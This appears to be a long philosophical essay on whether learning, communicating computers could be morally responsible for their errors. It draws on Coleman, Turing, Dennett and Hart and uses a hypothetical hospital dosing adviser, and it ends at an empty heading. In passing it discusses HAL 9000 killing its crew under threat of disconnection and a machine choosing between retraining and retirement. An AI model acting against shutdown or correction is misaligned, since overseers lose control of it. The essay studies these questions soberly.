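# Could learning computers that communicate be morally responsible for their own errors?

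## What it would mean for an error to be a computer's own

Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes it fitting to praise or blame the person for the act. Western philosophers have mostly reserved it for human beings. Their standard view is that when a computer makes a harmful mistake, either the people who built, bought or operated it are responsible or nobody is, because computers are not responsible beings. According to the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most philosophers agree that current computers are not moral agents, meaning beings that can be morally responsible for what they do. Kari Coleman argued in *Responsible Computers* that a computer with learning algorithms and communication skills could be morally responsible if people designed it correctly.

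"Error" and "responsible" each have several meanings, which an example helps to separate. Suppose a hospital uses a computer adviser that learns from past cases and discusses its advice with the staff. A patient who weighs 60 kg needs 6 mg of a drug, but the adviser recommends 30 mg. The nurse thinks this looks high and asks about it, and the adviser answers that similar patients have needed 30 mg. The nurse gives the dose, and it harms the patient.

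Machines with the main abilities of the adviser in the imaginary hospital already exist. As of late 2026, language models (neural networks trained on text, and usually trained further on feedback) hold long conversations, answer specialist questions and give reasons for their answers when a user asks. They also search records, write and run programs, and carry out long jobs with little supervision when they have access to software tools. Developers retrain them, and some products store notes from earlier work for later use. Whether an error could be a computer's own is therefore a question about machines already in use as well as future ones.

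### Four kinds of error

For a body weight of 60 kg, the correct dose of 6 mg is 0.1 mg per kilogram, and a dose of 30 mg is 0.5 mg per kilogram. The wrong rate could have entered the calculation in at least four ways.

| Kind of error | How the adviser arrives at 30 mg | Where the explanation leads |
|---|---|---|
| Design fault | The developers wrote 0.5 mg per kilogram into the dosing rules. | To the developers |
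| Misuse | Someone on the ward selected a different drug, for which 0.5 mg per kilogram is correct. | To the staff, or to whoever laid out a confusing menu |
| Malfunction | A failing memory chip corrupted the stored rate. | To the hardware and the people who maintain it |
| Inferential mistake | The design is sound, the staff entered the right data and the hardware works. From past cases the system inferred that this patient belonged to a group needing 0.5 mg per kilogram, which was false. | To the system's handling of this case |

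Real accidents often mix these. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and exaggerated claims of reliability among the causes. One operator was so used to the machine's cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them, and so she missed an overdose. It is hard to divide blame among the people involved, but nothing in the case gives a reason to blame the machine, because its errors trace back to what people wrote, failed to test, or overlooked.

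In a paper on whether machines can think, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) drew a related distinction between "errors of functioning" and "errors of conclusion". Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how it was designed to. Errors of conclusion can arise only once someone attaches a meaning to the machine's output. A machine that types a false sentence makes an error of conclusion even if every part works. This second category includes more than mistakes of inference. Turing gives the perverse example of a machine that types "0 = 1" repeatedly, which is an error of conclusion even though the falsehood comes from the programmer and not from a faulty inference by the machine.

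Only the inferential mistake could plausibly be a computer's own error. With a design fault, the error exists before the patient arrives, and the adviser merely carries it out. The software ethicist Donald Gotterbarn objected to the word "bug" because "programmer error" would remind people whose error it was. With misuse, the adviser correctly answers the wrong question. A malfunction is like a seizure that jerks a surgeon's hand. Something goes wrong in the surgeon's body, but the surgeon has not misjudged where to cut. With an inferential mistake, no person chose 30 mg or the rule that produced it, and explaining the figure requires describing how the system weighed this patient's record against earlier ones. The philosopher John Snapper asked about such cases in 1985, when he considered well-designed computers that work properly and still err.

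One could reply that a better design would have given 6 mg, so the inferential mistake is also a design fault, only harder to find. If this reply works, every computer error belongs to the designers and the list has three entries. Whether it works depends on what we can reasonably expect of a design.

### Why a capable system must be fallible

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, considered this question through HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL's makers describe it as incapable of error, yet its name stands for "Heuristically programmed Algorithmic computer". Dennett finds these descriptions nearly contradictory. A heuristic is a shortcut that programmers use when the number of possibilities to check grows too fast for any increase in computing speed to keep up. The program leaves some possibilities unexamined, and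 the right answer may be among them. The chance of this can be very low, but it cannot be zero.

The adviser faces the same difficulty. Even if a patient's record held only thirty yes-or-no facts, there would be 2³⁰ possible records, more than a billion, and no hospital has an earlier case to match each one. The adviser therefore has to treat patients as alike when they differ in ways that have seldom mattered, and occasionally those differences do matter. Turing likewise held that any machine that draws general conclusions from particular cases uses a method that will occasionally lead to wrong results.

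Dennett also quotes Turing's remark that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Today in Science History's *Turing Quotes* traces it to a lecture Turing gave to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947. Turing's setting was narrower than Dennett's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that he was referring to theorems about mathematical proof, which imply that a machine that never gives a wrong answer about the truth of mathematical statements must sometimes give no answer. Turing thought that fair play required letting the machine guess and sometimes blunder, as mathematicians do. The theorems don't cover drug doses, so for the adviser the arguments from shortcuts and from past cases are stronger than Turing's remark.

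*Intelligent Machinery*, Turing's 1948 report, gives the best illustration (in Copeland's edition). As a boy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have added 15 + 18 + 21 and so on up to 54 at a glance, by noticing that the numbers rise in equal steps. Turing imagines giving him another sum, 23 + 34 + 45 and so on, whose numbers also seem to rise in equal steps, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might use his shortcut and get the total wrong by one, while less able children, adding the numbers one by one, would probably get it right. His error would come from the same ability that makes him good at sums, and one would not say that his teacher had made the mistake.

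This answers the general claim that all inferential mistakes are design faults, which would put designers at fault for failing to build something that nobody could build. But the argument shows only that a system like the adviser must err somewhere, not that it had to err in this case. A simple rule blocking any dose above 10 mg without a doctor's signature would have protected the patient, and whoever left it out may be to blame for that, even if the inference was the system's own.

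Credit raises the same issue as blame. Turing compared the view that a machine's intelligence merely reflects its creator's with the view that a teacher deserves the credit for a pupil's discoveries. A teacher may be pleased with the teaching method, but would claim credit only for results he or she had taught the pupil directly. Dennett applied similar reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. Feng-hsiung Hsu, its principal designer, did not find the winning moves and would not have dared to play some of them. If Deep Blue won the game, it is likewise natural to say that the adviser got the dose wrong. But Dennett immediately added that counting as Kasparov's opponent falls well short of full moral responsibility, so a move can be a chess program's own without the program being the kind of thing one could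 reproach for it.

### Hart's four senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four main senses of "responsible". *Hart on Responsibility* recounts that he introduced them with a story about a drunken sea captain. In one sense, a captain is responsible for the passengers' safety. In a second, a storm may be responsible for the ship's loss. In a third, a court may find the captain responsible and order him to pay. In a fourth, a doctor may testify that the captain was sane, and so responsible for his actions. Coleman defined the four senses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2004), and they give different results for the adviser.

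Role-responsibility is the set of duties that go with a person's social role. The adviser's job is to recommend doses, and the nurse's job includes checking them. It is less clear that the adviser has duties, since even an infusion pump has a job. The philosopher Arthur Kuflik therefore listed "functional role responsibility" separately from role responsibility proper, and the adviser has at least the functional kind.

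Causal responsibility requires only that one thing brought about another. The adviser is causally responsible because the nurse would not have given 30 mg without the recommendation. The nurse and the drug are causally responsible too. Causal responsibility doesn't imply blame, since storms and toddlers also cause harm without being to blame for it.

Liability-responsibility concerns who must pay for harm that breaks the law. It usually involves fault, which the philosopher Joel Feinberg divided into three conditions. First, the act must have caused the harm. Second, the agent must have made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence. Third, the harm must be of the sort that the act made likely. An overdose makes poisoning likely, but the size of the dose would have been irrelevant if the nurse had instead dropped the tray on the patient's foot. In the invented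 case, the first and third conditions hold, but the second may not, because it is doubtful that a computer can do anything on purpose or be negligent. The law can avoid this problem through strict liability, which makes a producer pay without proof of fault. A hospital or manufacturer might then owe the patient money even though nobody deserved moral blame.

Capacity-responsibility is the ability to understand what moral or legal norms require, to reason about what to do given those requirements, and to act on the conclusion. Nicola Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two parts in Hart's idea, a cognitive capacity to grasp the considerations that bear on an action and a volitional capacity to direct one's own behaviour. The adviser processes the fact that overdoses injure people, and its recommendations vary with the facts. The standard view and Coleman's disagree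 about whether this amounts to grasping a consideration and directing its behaviour. The other three senses of responsibility could all apply, in some form, to a machine that nobody would blame.

### Conditions, excuses and exemptions

Capacity is a standing feature of a person, but responsibility for a particular harm requires more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most analyses share three conditions. The person must have causally contributed to the outcome and had some control over it. They must have known, or been able to consider, what might follow. They must also have been free to act without outside compulsion, although what this freedom amounts to is the most disputed of the three.

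The nurse clearly meets the causal condition. The knowledge condition is harder to judge, since people tend to defer to a machine that seems better informed than they are. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an advanced automated defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the *Vincennes*'s identification because they believed it had information they lacked. A nurse who gives 30 mg on the adviser's word is in a similar position. The nurse did not know that the dose was wrong but had noticed that it looked high, so the knowledge condition depends on whether asking the adviser was enough of a check. The freedom condition depends partly on the hospital's rules. A policy that obliges staff to follow the system's advice even when they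 disagree with it would weaken the case for blaming the nurse and strengthen the case for blaming whoever wrote the policy.

The causal condition is again the easy one for the adviser. The other two depend on whether a computer can know anything and whether a programmed system can be free, and details about this patient cannot settle either question.

Philosophers use "agent" for the one who acts and "patient" for the one affected. A moral patient is a being that can be wronged, whether or not it can be responsible. Newborn babies, for example, are moral patients but not moral agents. Whether the adviser could be responsible for the overdose is a question about moral agency, and someone could answer it without deciding whether a computer can be wronged.

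A person can escape blame through an excuse or an exemption. An excuse is a reason not to blame a responsible being for one act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. If the pharmacy had mislabeled the vial, the nurse would have this kind of excuse. An exemption is a reason not to treat a being as responsible at all. Infants are exempt, which is why people do not resent them. Daniel Tigard's *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), a paper on how people might hold machines responsible, cites the philosopher Gary Watson for this distinction.

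The standard view holds that computers are exempt from responsibility. Saying that the adviser had bad data offers an excuse instead, and an excuse makes sense only for a being that might otherwise have been to blame. Dennett considered insanity, brainwashing, ignorance, and duress as possible defences for HAL, the duress being that the crew were about to disconnect it. Coleman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took the fact that such pleas seriously apply to HAL as an implicit sign that HAL is a candidate for responsibility. This inference is stronger for ignorance and duress, which excuse a competent agent, than for severe insanity, which can remove competence altogether and then works as an exemption.

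The distinction also shows that the dosing case is incomplete, because an inferential mistake may be excusable. If nothing in the records suggested that this patient was unusual, a human doctor who reached the same conclusion would have made a reasonable mistake and would not deserve blame. Suppose instead that the records included a blood test that should have ruled out the higher dose, and the adviser gave it too little weight. Even a well-built system can occasionally make this mistake, as a good doctor can, but the doctor would have no excuse. If the adviser is still not to blame, it is because it is exempt, and defenders of the standard view need to explain why.

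### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Even among people, responsibility does not seem to be all or nothing. Watson (1996) distinguished two senses, attributability and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his terms but notes a dispute about whether the distinction is meaningful. David Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for three senses. Matthew Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, describes people who seem responsible in one way but not in another.

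Attributability is the kind of responsibility an agent has for an act that expresses the agent's own character or values. On Shoemaker's account, a psychopath's cruelty is attributable to him and contempt is a fitting response to it, even though his ability to understand why other people's interests should count is seriously impaired.

Answerability is the kind of responsibility an agent has when others can ask for her reasons and she can give them. Shoemaker sets a fairly high standard, requiring the agent to be able to say why she did one thing instead of another. To do that, she must see the reasons for the option she rejected. A manager who promoted one colleague over another is answerable in this way because the disappointed candidate can ask for the comparison and criticise it.

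Accountability is the kind of responsibility that makes it fitting for others to blame the agent, impose a sanction, or demand that the agent repair the harm. Shoemaker ties it more narrowly to anger and gratitude, and to the regard that people show one another. His example is an adult with a mild intellectual disability who hurts someone. It may be unfair to criticise her for poor moral judgment, but fair to want her to feel what she has done. Shoemaker also thinks that people who feel this kind of anger are demanding that the wrongdoer acknowledge the wrong, so the anger is fitting only towards someone able to do so. Talbert doubts this, because people go on blaming the dead, who will never acknowledge anything.

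Smith (2012) does not accept the division and defends a unified account in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker under the same main title. Usage of the terms also varies. Lacey uses "answerability" for responsibility in general, and Coleman's encyclopedia entry uses "accountability or answerability", without distinguishing the two, to describe the work of Kuflik and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum.

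The threefold version is useful for judging a machine because it allows a partial answer. The adviser might have a stable, learned tendency towards high doses, and the 30 mg might express it; one can then argue about whether such a tendency counts as character. When the nurse asks "why 30 and not 6?", the adviser answers, and one can ask whether its answer gives the considerations that actually produced the figure. Accountability requires more. *Holding others responsible* quotes Watson describing responsibility as a three-term relation, in which someone is responsible to others for something, so the adviser would have to be responsible to the patient for the overdose. The hospital can retrain the adviser or switch it off, but it can do much the same with a faulty scanner, and the patient may reasonably feel that nobody has yet answered for the harm.

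## The case against responsible computers and Coleman's case for them

Two arguments support the standard view that the adviser cannot be to blame for the overdose. The first is that computers lack something that every responsible being has. The second is that blaming a computer hides whoever is really at fault. The abstract of Coleman's *Responsible Computers* presents these as one popular line of thought, but only the first can show that computers are not responsible, since the second can show only that it is unwise to blame them.

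### What computers supposedly lack

Coleman's 2004 survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the philosopher John Ladd, who in 1989 called it "a bit of an anthropomorphic nonsense" to hold any system morally responsible. He meant social systems as well as machines, and people often blame social systems such as companies and government departments. Anyone who thinks an oil company itself, and not just its managers, can be to blame for a spill already rejects Ladd's claim about social systems and needs a separate reason to exclude computers.

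Coleman remarks that many authors simply assume that computers are not candidates for responsibility. Others name a capacity that responsible beings must have and computers don't. The main candidates are:

- Intentionality, which is the property of being about something, as a belief is about the weather. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, relying on the philosopher John Searle, argued that computers lack it.
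- Freedom. If the programmer controls the program, the programmer seems to control whatever the computer does. Snapper considered this worry but concluded that computers are capable of deliberate choice.
- The right attitude to one's own decisions. Snapper thought that a computer could not regret a decision, for example, and he used Aristotle's account of responsibility to conclude that its decisions are not voluntary.
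- Fellow feeling. H. S. Thompson argued that a computer acting as a judge would have to recognise that it shared in humanity with the people before it. Otherwise it would lack compassion and could not take responsibility for its decisions.
- Something to lose. Edmund Ronald and Moshe Sipper, in *Intelligence is not Enough* (2001), observed that people can pay for their wrongdoing because they want to survive, stay free and keep their good standing. They asked what could motivate a machine.

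A computer without intentionality or freedom would arguably not act, so its behavior would not be attributable to it. If instead it felt no regret or compassion and had nothing to lose, it might still act and explain itself, but it would be a poor target for blame and so would not be accountable.

The argument against responsible computers succeeds if computers lack even one capacity that responsibility requires. A defender of Coleman's view therefore has to address each proposed capacity, by showing either that a computer could have it or that responsibility doesn't require it. But Coleman's conclusion is about computers that people could build, so showing that existing computers lack a capacity is not enough to refute it.

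### The people behind the machine

Nissenbaum listed four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. Many people contribute to each system, everyone expects and excuses bugs, it is easy to blame the computer, and owners enjoy the rights of ownership without accepting liability. Coleman's survey gives several reasons why the computer is easy to blame. It is usually closest to the harm, while the people who built it are far away. Users readily attribute intentions to it, especially when its makers give it a human manner. It also does work that a person used to do and answer for, so the responsibility seems to have passed to it too. Finally, people who assume that each harm has only one culprit stop looking once they have blamed the computer.

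In the dosing case, the hospital could truthfully report that the system recommended the wrong dose. The report would not mention who decided that doses above 10 mg did not need a doctor's signature, or who told the staff how far to trust the system.

Users also expect too much of computers and blame them when they disappoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* connect this with R. Jay Wallace's theory of responsibility, which links blame and resentment to violated expectations. But "expect" can mean predict, as when people expect a lift to arrive, or demand, as when they expect a friend to keep a promise. A failed prediction is a reason for surprise or annoyance, whereas resentment makes sense only if the other party could have understood the demand. Users who blame a computer for disappointing them may have confused a prediction with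 a demand.

These arguments are a good reason to look past the machine, but they don't show that it is blameless. Managers can also make a scapegoat of a junior clerk who did make a mistake, by using it to distract attention from their own, and nobody would conclude that clerks can't be responsible. Ladd himself pointed out that one person's responsibility doesn't rule out anyone else's. Blaming the computer lets people off only if they treat blame as a fixed amount to be shared out, and whether they do has to be tested by experiment. Nissenbaum's rule is to assume that someone is responsible for a malfunction unless careful consideration shows that it was nobody's fault. One could follow that rule and still ask whether the machine was responsible too.

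A related complaint is that blaming a computer is useless. A writer on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2023) asked what good it would do for an applicant whose case a computer decides. The applicant probably cannot ask the computer for reasons, cannot challenge it, and may not know whom to petition instead. Some of this no longer holds for computers that converse, such as the adviser, which gives reasons when the nurse asks for them. But if the adviser cannot reopen a case after someone shows it a mistake, complaining to it is still useless.

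Coleman's survey describes two opposite remedies for the temptation to blame computers. Friedman and others recommended designs that make it clear that the computer is not responsible. In these designs, users handle files and objects directly, without a seeming intermediary, and the system only recommends, leaving a person free to decide. The adviser follows half of these recommendations, because it leaves the decision to a person but talks like a colleague. The other remedy is to build computers that are responsible. Coleman notes that everyone assumes computers must be at least as accurate, efficient and reliable as the people they replace, but that there has been little effort to make them as responsible.

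### Coleman's argument, step by step

*Responsible Computers* argues that this second remedy is possible. Its abstract is undated but mentions two decades of work on responsibility for computer errors. Several of the papers that shaped the debate, including Snapper's, appeared in 1985, so the abstract probably dates from the early 2000s. Coleman was then at the University of British Columbia, according to IACAP's conference programme, *CAP 2001 at Carnegie Mellon* (2001).

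The abstract outlines the argument in one paragraph. The sentences marked "reconstruction" below are not in the abstract, but they seem necessary to the argument.

1. Computers now serve as advisers, decision-makers and actors.
2. When people assign blame, they traditionally look to whoever advised, decided or acted.
3. We should therefore rethink our reluctance to blame computers and look seriously into whether people could build responsible ones.
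4. Moral responsibility is a matter of being able to respond to one's environment and one's peers.
5. Autonomy is competence, not choice.
6. There is an alternative interpretation of "could have done otherwise". Reconstruction: a computer could meet the requirement on this interpretation.
7. Intentionality includes both meaning and purpose. Reconstruction: a computer could have both.
8. Reconstruction: learning algorithms would let a computer respond to its environment, and communication skills would let it respond to its peers.
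9. A computer with learning algorithms and communication skills could therefore be morally responsible, if people designed it correctly.

The point about roles shows only that the question deserves investigation. Filling a role does not prove that something has the capacities people usually bring to it. For example, people can use a coin to settle who bats first, or take advice from a horoscope to stay at home. Ladd and Coleman both started from the fact that computers do jobs for which people used to be responsible, but Ladd used it to explain the illusion that computers have taken over the responsibility.

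Coleman's best reply is that some roles are harder to fill than others. A coin can replace a decision-maker only where any decision will do. If a machine advises on doses as well as a doctor does, across thousands of varied cases, then either the job needs less understanding than we thought or the machine understands more than we thought. Thompson proposed giving computers something like the training, certification and assessment that prepare people for responsible work. This would produce evidence of skill, but medical boards examine candidates whom everyone already regards as responsible adults, so their exams aren't designed to test whether a candidate can be held responsible.

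Richard Lucas made the same observation about roles in *Socially Responsible (Moral) Autonomous Software Agents*, noting that people are giving up control to computers such as autopilots and intensive-care systems. He concluded that we ought to demand moral responsibility from software agents, though he held that current ones don't have it. He asked what the point would be of demanding less of computers than of people. One answer is that a demand makes sense only if something could meet it, and Coleman set out to show that computers could.

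Her case therefore depends mostly on defining responsibility as an ability to respond. Taken literally, this definition is too broad, because a thermostat responds to its environment, and two thermostats on the same network respond to each other. Coleman presumably meant something closer to what philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and to act differently when the reasons differ. The adviser met only the literal definition when the nurse said that 30 mg looked high. It gave a fluent answer but did not treat the nurse's doubt as a reason to check the record again, as a good colleague would have.

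The definition also does not specify who a computer's peers are. If they are other computers, responding to them would not make the adviser responsible to the patient. If they are people, the adviser must be able to take part in the human practice of making and answering complaints. Thompson's point about shared humanity is a reason to doubt that it can.

Treating autonomy as competence helps Coleman's case because people can test competence. An experienced nurse who sees a dangerous dose may stop without choosing between stopping and going ahead. The nurse simply knows the job, and the act is still the nurse's own. But competence is always specific to some activity, and Deep Blue was competent only at chess. Moral responsibility seems to require competence at noticing what matters to other people, which a machine could lack even if it got nearly every dose right.

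The other two replies concern freedom and intentionality, and both are contested. Compatibilists, who think people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do, often take "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. Coleman may have meant something like this. In her survey, she cites Dennett and William Bechtel, who both thought a computer could have intentionality.

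None of Coleman's replies in the abstract addresses the objection that computers feel no regret or compassion and have nothing to lose. She knew of the objection, since she reports in her survey Snapper's view that computers cannot have the right attitude to their decisions. She might reply that these things matter only as ways of responding to one's peers, so a machine could meet the requirement without feeling anything if it apologised, made amends and changed its behaviour. Someone who thinks an apology without regret is worthless will not accept this.

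Matching learning to the environment and communication to peers is an interpretation, and should not be applied too strictly, since the adviser also learns from what the staff tell it. Coleman's 2001 paper *Android Arete* ("arete" is Greek for excellence or virtue) gives this interpretation some indirect support. Jakob Stenseke of Lund University lists the paper among proposals to base artificial moral agents on virtue ethics, the tradition that puts character at the centre of morality. He explains that virtue ethics is attractive because it emphasises moral development, and so suggests how machines could learn from experience and adapt to complex human norms. He adds that hardly anyone has tried to implement it in machines, because it is hard to put into computational terms.

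Finally, "if designed correctly" is ambiguous. It could mean that learning and communication are enough for responsibility as long as they work well. In that case the adviser, which has both, is already responsible or close to it. Or it could mean that learning and communication are two of the requirements and that the design must supply the others. The conclusion is then much easier to defend, but it isn't very informative until someone specifies the others.

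### From tool to child

Coleman begins by arguing that thinking of computers as tools makes it hard even to conceive of a responsible computer. She proposes thinking of them as children instead.

*False Frankensteins*, a paper about the costs of mastery over computers, gives an extreme version of the view that computers are tools. It calls them "our perfect slaves", which perform exactly the steps people command, with "neither initiative nor rebellion". The word "slaves" is odd here, because real slaves were people who could take the initiative, rebel, and be to blame for what they did. Serving someone else's purposes does not remove responsibility. If an employer uses an accountant to commit fraud, the accountant is still guilty.

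The claim about exact commands is more important. It fits three of the four kinds of error in the dosing case. A design fault is like a badly made hammer, misuse is like hitting the wrong nail, and a malfunction is like the head flying off. It does not fit the inferential mistake, because nobody commanded the adviser to put this patient in the higher-dose group. In his 1950 paper, Turing addressed the apparent paradox of how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed while more temporary rules change. He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while legislatures pass and repeal laws under it. The adviser follows its learning rules exactly, so the tool picture is right about those, but the 30 mg figure came from a rule it had learned.

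The idea of the machine as a child also originated in this paper. Turing wanted a machine that could pass for a person in conversation, and he suggested writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one to imitate an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Part of the education would use punishment signals, which would make whatever had just happened less likely to recur, and reward signals, which would make it more likely. Turing noted that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings.

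Turing also saw that rewards and punishments would not be enough. If they are the teacher's only means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is limited, roughly, to the number of signals. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The machine therefore also needed instructions in a language. Turing cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education is possible without the usual senses as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. He had combined learning with communication half a century before Coleman, but he treated them as means of producing intelligence and drew no conclusion about blame.

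Turing expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine but still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. This part of the comparison is the most useful to Coleman, and it describes the developers of a language model fairly well. They choose the training text and the feedback, but they do not write the rule behind each answer and often cannot say what it is.

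Ronald and Sipper applied the comparison to blame. They imagined a "Turing Chatterbox", a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a person's, working as a doctor or a financial adviser. They compared the current practice of holding manufacturers responsible for their products to holding parents responsible for what their children do, and asked what happens "once the child flies the coop". They thought that as the machines became more complex and autonomous, the maker would look less like a manufacturer with a guaranteed product and more like a parent. They also objected to scrapping machines that make mistakes, since nobody kills children the first time they misbehave. In one of their scenarios, a machine called Dr. Jackson diagnoses colds in three patients who have advanced pneumonia, and a medical board lets it choose between retraining and retirement.

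Dr. Jackson's choice assumes what the comparison was supposed to make plausible. A board can offer a machine two options and record its answer, but the choice means something only if the machine cares whether it goes on practising. Ronald and Sipper leave open whether machines would ever have motives like ours.

They also describe the new arrangement as parenting a child "caveat emptor", or "let the buyer beware". Real children have no buyers, but in the dosing case one company raised the "child", a hospital bought it, and a patient suffered from its mistake. Parents gradually stop answering for their children because the children take over their own lives and earnings. A manufacturer keeps earning from its machine, so it is much less clear why its responsibility should fade. Here the child metaphor could provide the kind of excuse that worried Nissenbaum.

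### Children grow up

The most obvious problem with the metaphor is that young children are exempt from responsibility. If the adviser is like a three-year-old, the standard view is correct and nobody should blame it for the overdose.

But children don't stay exempt from responsibility, and the metaphor is about how they become responsible. Parents ask a child why he hit his sister before he can give a proper answer, partly so that he will learn to give one. Eduardo Mendieta and Alan Wagner (2024), in *The Aristotelian Robot*, likewise hold that human beings become moral through socialisation. Treating a machine as if it were partly responsible might then be a stage in making it responsible. Bechtel made a similar point when he wrote that people would still "bear responsibility for preparing these systems to take responsibility".

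This works for children because they have the potential to grow into responsible adults, which training alone doesn't create. In a shorter version of their argument, in *What Use is a Turing Chatterbox?* (2000), Ronald and Sipper remarked that golden retrievers, baboons, teenagers and chatterboxes will all make mistakes or get up to mischief. People raise and train golden retrievers carefully, and the dogs learn what their owners want, but only the teenagers will grow up to be responsible. Whether a learning machine is more like a teenager or a retriever depends on its capacities, so the metaphor cannot settle the question. Mendieta and Wagner think that morality involves feeling before it engages reason. If so, a machine without feelings could go through a child's whole education without learning what mattered in it.

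Another difference is that a machine's makers choose its aims. Parents influence what their children care about, but they start with a child who already gets hungry, bored and jealous, and often wants the opposite of what they do. Turing's plan gave the experimenter far more power. The experimenter would design the machine's starting structure, as heredity does for a child, and then keep or reject each version, as natural selection does. If a company built the adviser to shorten hospital stays and it recommended higher doses as a result, it seems natural to blame the company.

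There are two good replies. First, a machine may learn aims that nobody intended, so choosing how to train it is not the same as choosing its aims. Second, people do not escape responsibility just because someone deliberately formed their character. A woman whose parents raised her from birth to be a ruthless lawyer is still to blame for lying in court if she can see what is wrong with it.

The second reply assumes that she can question what her parents taught her, and people may not want to give machines this ability. The philosopher James Moor argued in 1979 that computers should never have the power to decide our basic goals and values, because we want them to work for our ends. A machine that could not question the goals people gave it would remain like a child in that respect, however much it learned. Moor's rule may well be wise, but it conflicts with building a responsible computer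 if responsibility includes the ability to reject bad goals.

### Copies and resets

A computer, unlike a child, can be copied or restored to an earlier state. Suppose the hospital runs the same adviser on forty wards, and the copy on one ward recommends the overdose. The next morning, a technician reinstalls last month's version on every ward. It is unclear which of these systems, if any, the patient could now reproach.

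Ronald and Sipper called a version of this the "slippery mind" problem. In their example, a patient, Miss Parker, consults a machine doctor that appears on her screen as a reassuring man in his fifties. When she calls again the next day, she sees a chimpanzee that tells her it is the same doctor. People normally find one mind in one body, so they rarely have to ask whom they are dealing with. As a first solution, Ronald and Sipper proposed putting the machine in a box with a lamp that would turn green only if the right system was inside. They worried more about trust than blame, but blame also depends on being able to identify the same agent later.

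Copying is less of a problem for attributability than for accountability. If all forty copies share a learned tendency towards high doses, it makes sense to attribute the tendency to their common system, and retraining that system would correct them all. Accountability, however, requires something to persist from the act until the reproach, and a version from before the overdose has no error of its own to acknowledge.

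Coleman's best reply is that people choose to copy and reset machines, and that neither is part of what a machine is. The hospital could keep one adviser running continuously, with a permanent record of its cases, and forbid anyone to erase it. Perhaps correct design would include this. But being able to restore an earlier version is also a safety measure, and Ladd insisted that people must remain able to intervene and take back control where a computer error could be disastrous. A hospital might have to give up some safety to get a machine that could answer for its mistakes, and patients could reasonably object.

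### Lucas on Coleman's Kantian computers

In an earlier paper, from 1996, Coleman applied Immanuel Kant's moral theory to computers. Lucas summarised and criticised that paper in *Coleman's Kantian Computers* (2007). Kant held that everything we observe follows causal laws, and he placed freedom in a separate "intelligible" realm that we cannot observe. Coleman compared the observable realm to a computer's hardware and the intelligible realm to its software. She proposed a program called Prational to carry out Kant's theory, with further programs for deriving moral principles, and concluded that a computer could be a person.

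Lucas objected that Coleman confused being a person with deserving moral consideration. We take trees and dogs into account when we decide what to do, but nobody thinks trees are moral persons, so a moral patient need not be a moral agent. Lucas recognised that Coleman had a more demanding standard in mind, based on Kant's distinction between acting in accordance with the moral law and acting from it, which means doing what is right because it is right. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only to keep customers meets just the lower standard, as does a program that always produces the right output.

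He also rejected the comparison with hardware and software, because software runs as a series of physical events, each with causes, and so belongs to the observable realm as much as the hardware does. He further objected that the programs for deriving principles run into the halting problem. No general method can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish, so a computer working out its duty might never reach an answer. Coleman gave no detail about what Prational would contain.

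*Responsible Computers* avoids several of these objections. Its account of responsibility does not mention Kant's two realms, and it is about being responsible, not about deserving consideration. But the complaint about missing detail still applies. The 1996 paper relied on a program that nobody had described, and the later abstract relies on a computer that someone has "designed correctly".

Lucas thought the earlier paper a useful starting point but preferred a different method. He sketched a scheme with 2,304 possible positions for assessing whether any being is a moral agent, without measuring it against human beings. This would make questions such as whether computers are like children unnecessary, "perhaps even pointless". It would also avoid the trouble with retrievers and teenagers, since one would examine the machine's own abilities directly. But Lucas said that a being's position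 in the scheme has no particular moral significance in itself. Someone would still have to decide which abilities make it fair to blame the adviser, and Coleman's definition of responsibility, though vague, was an attempt to do that.

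## Whether a computer can mean or intend anything

Intentionality, or aboutness, is different from intending to act. Someone who believes that it is raining has a state about the weather but need not intend anything, and a street map is about a city but has no intentions. Intending requires aboutness, since nobody can intend to give a drug without some representation of the drug. So a computer could intend something only if its states were about something, and even then it might have no intentions.

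Some of the disagreement over computers comes from treating the two ideas as one. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn denied that computers have intentionality, while Deborah Johnson held that they do, but all three concluded that computers are not moral agents. Friedman and Kahn define intentionality to include beliefs, desires, understanding, intentions and volition. Johnson's definition requires little more than that a thing's makers set it up to respond to its inputs in a certain way.

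### The Chinese room

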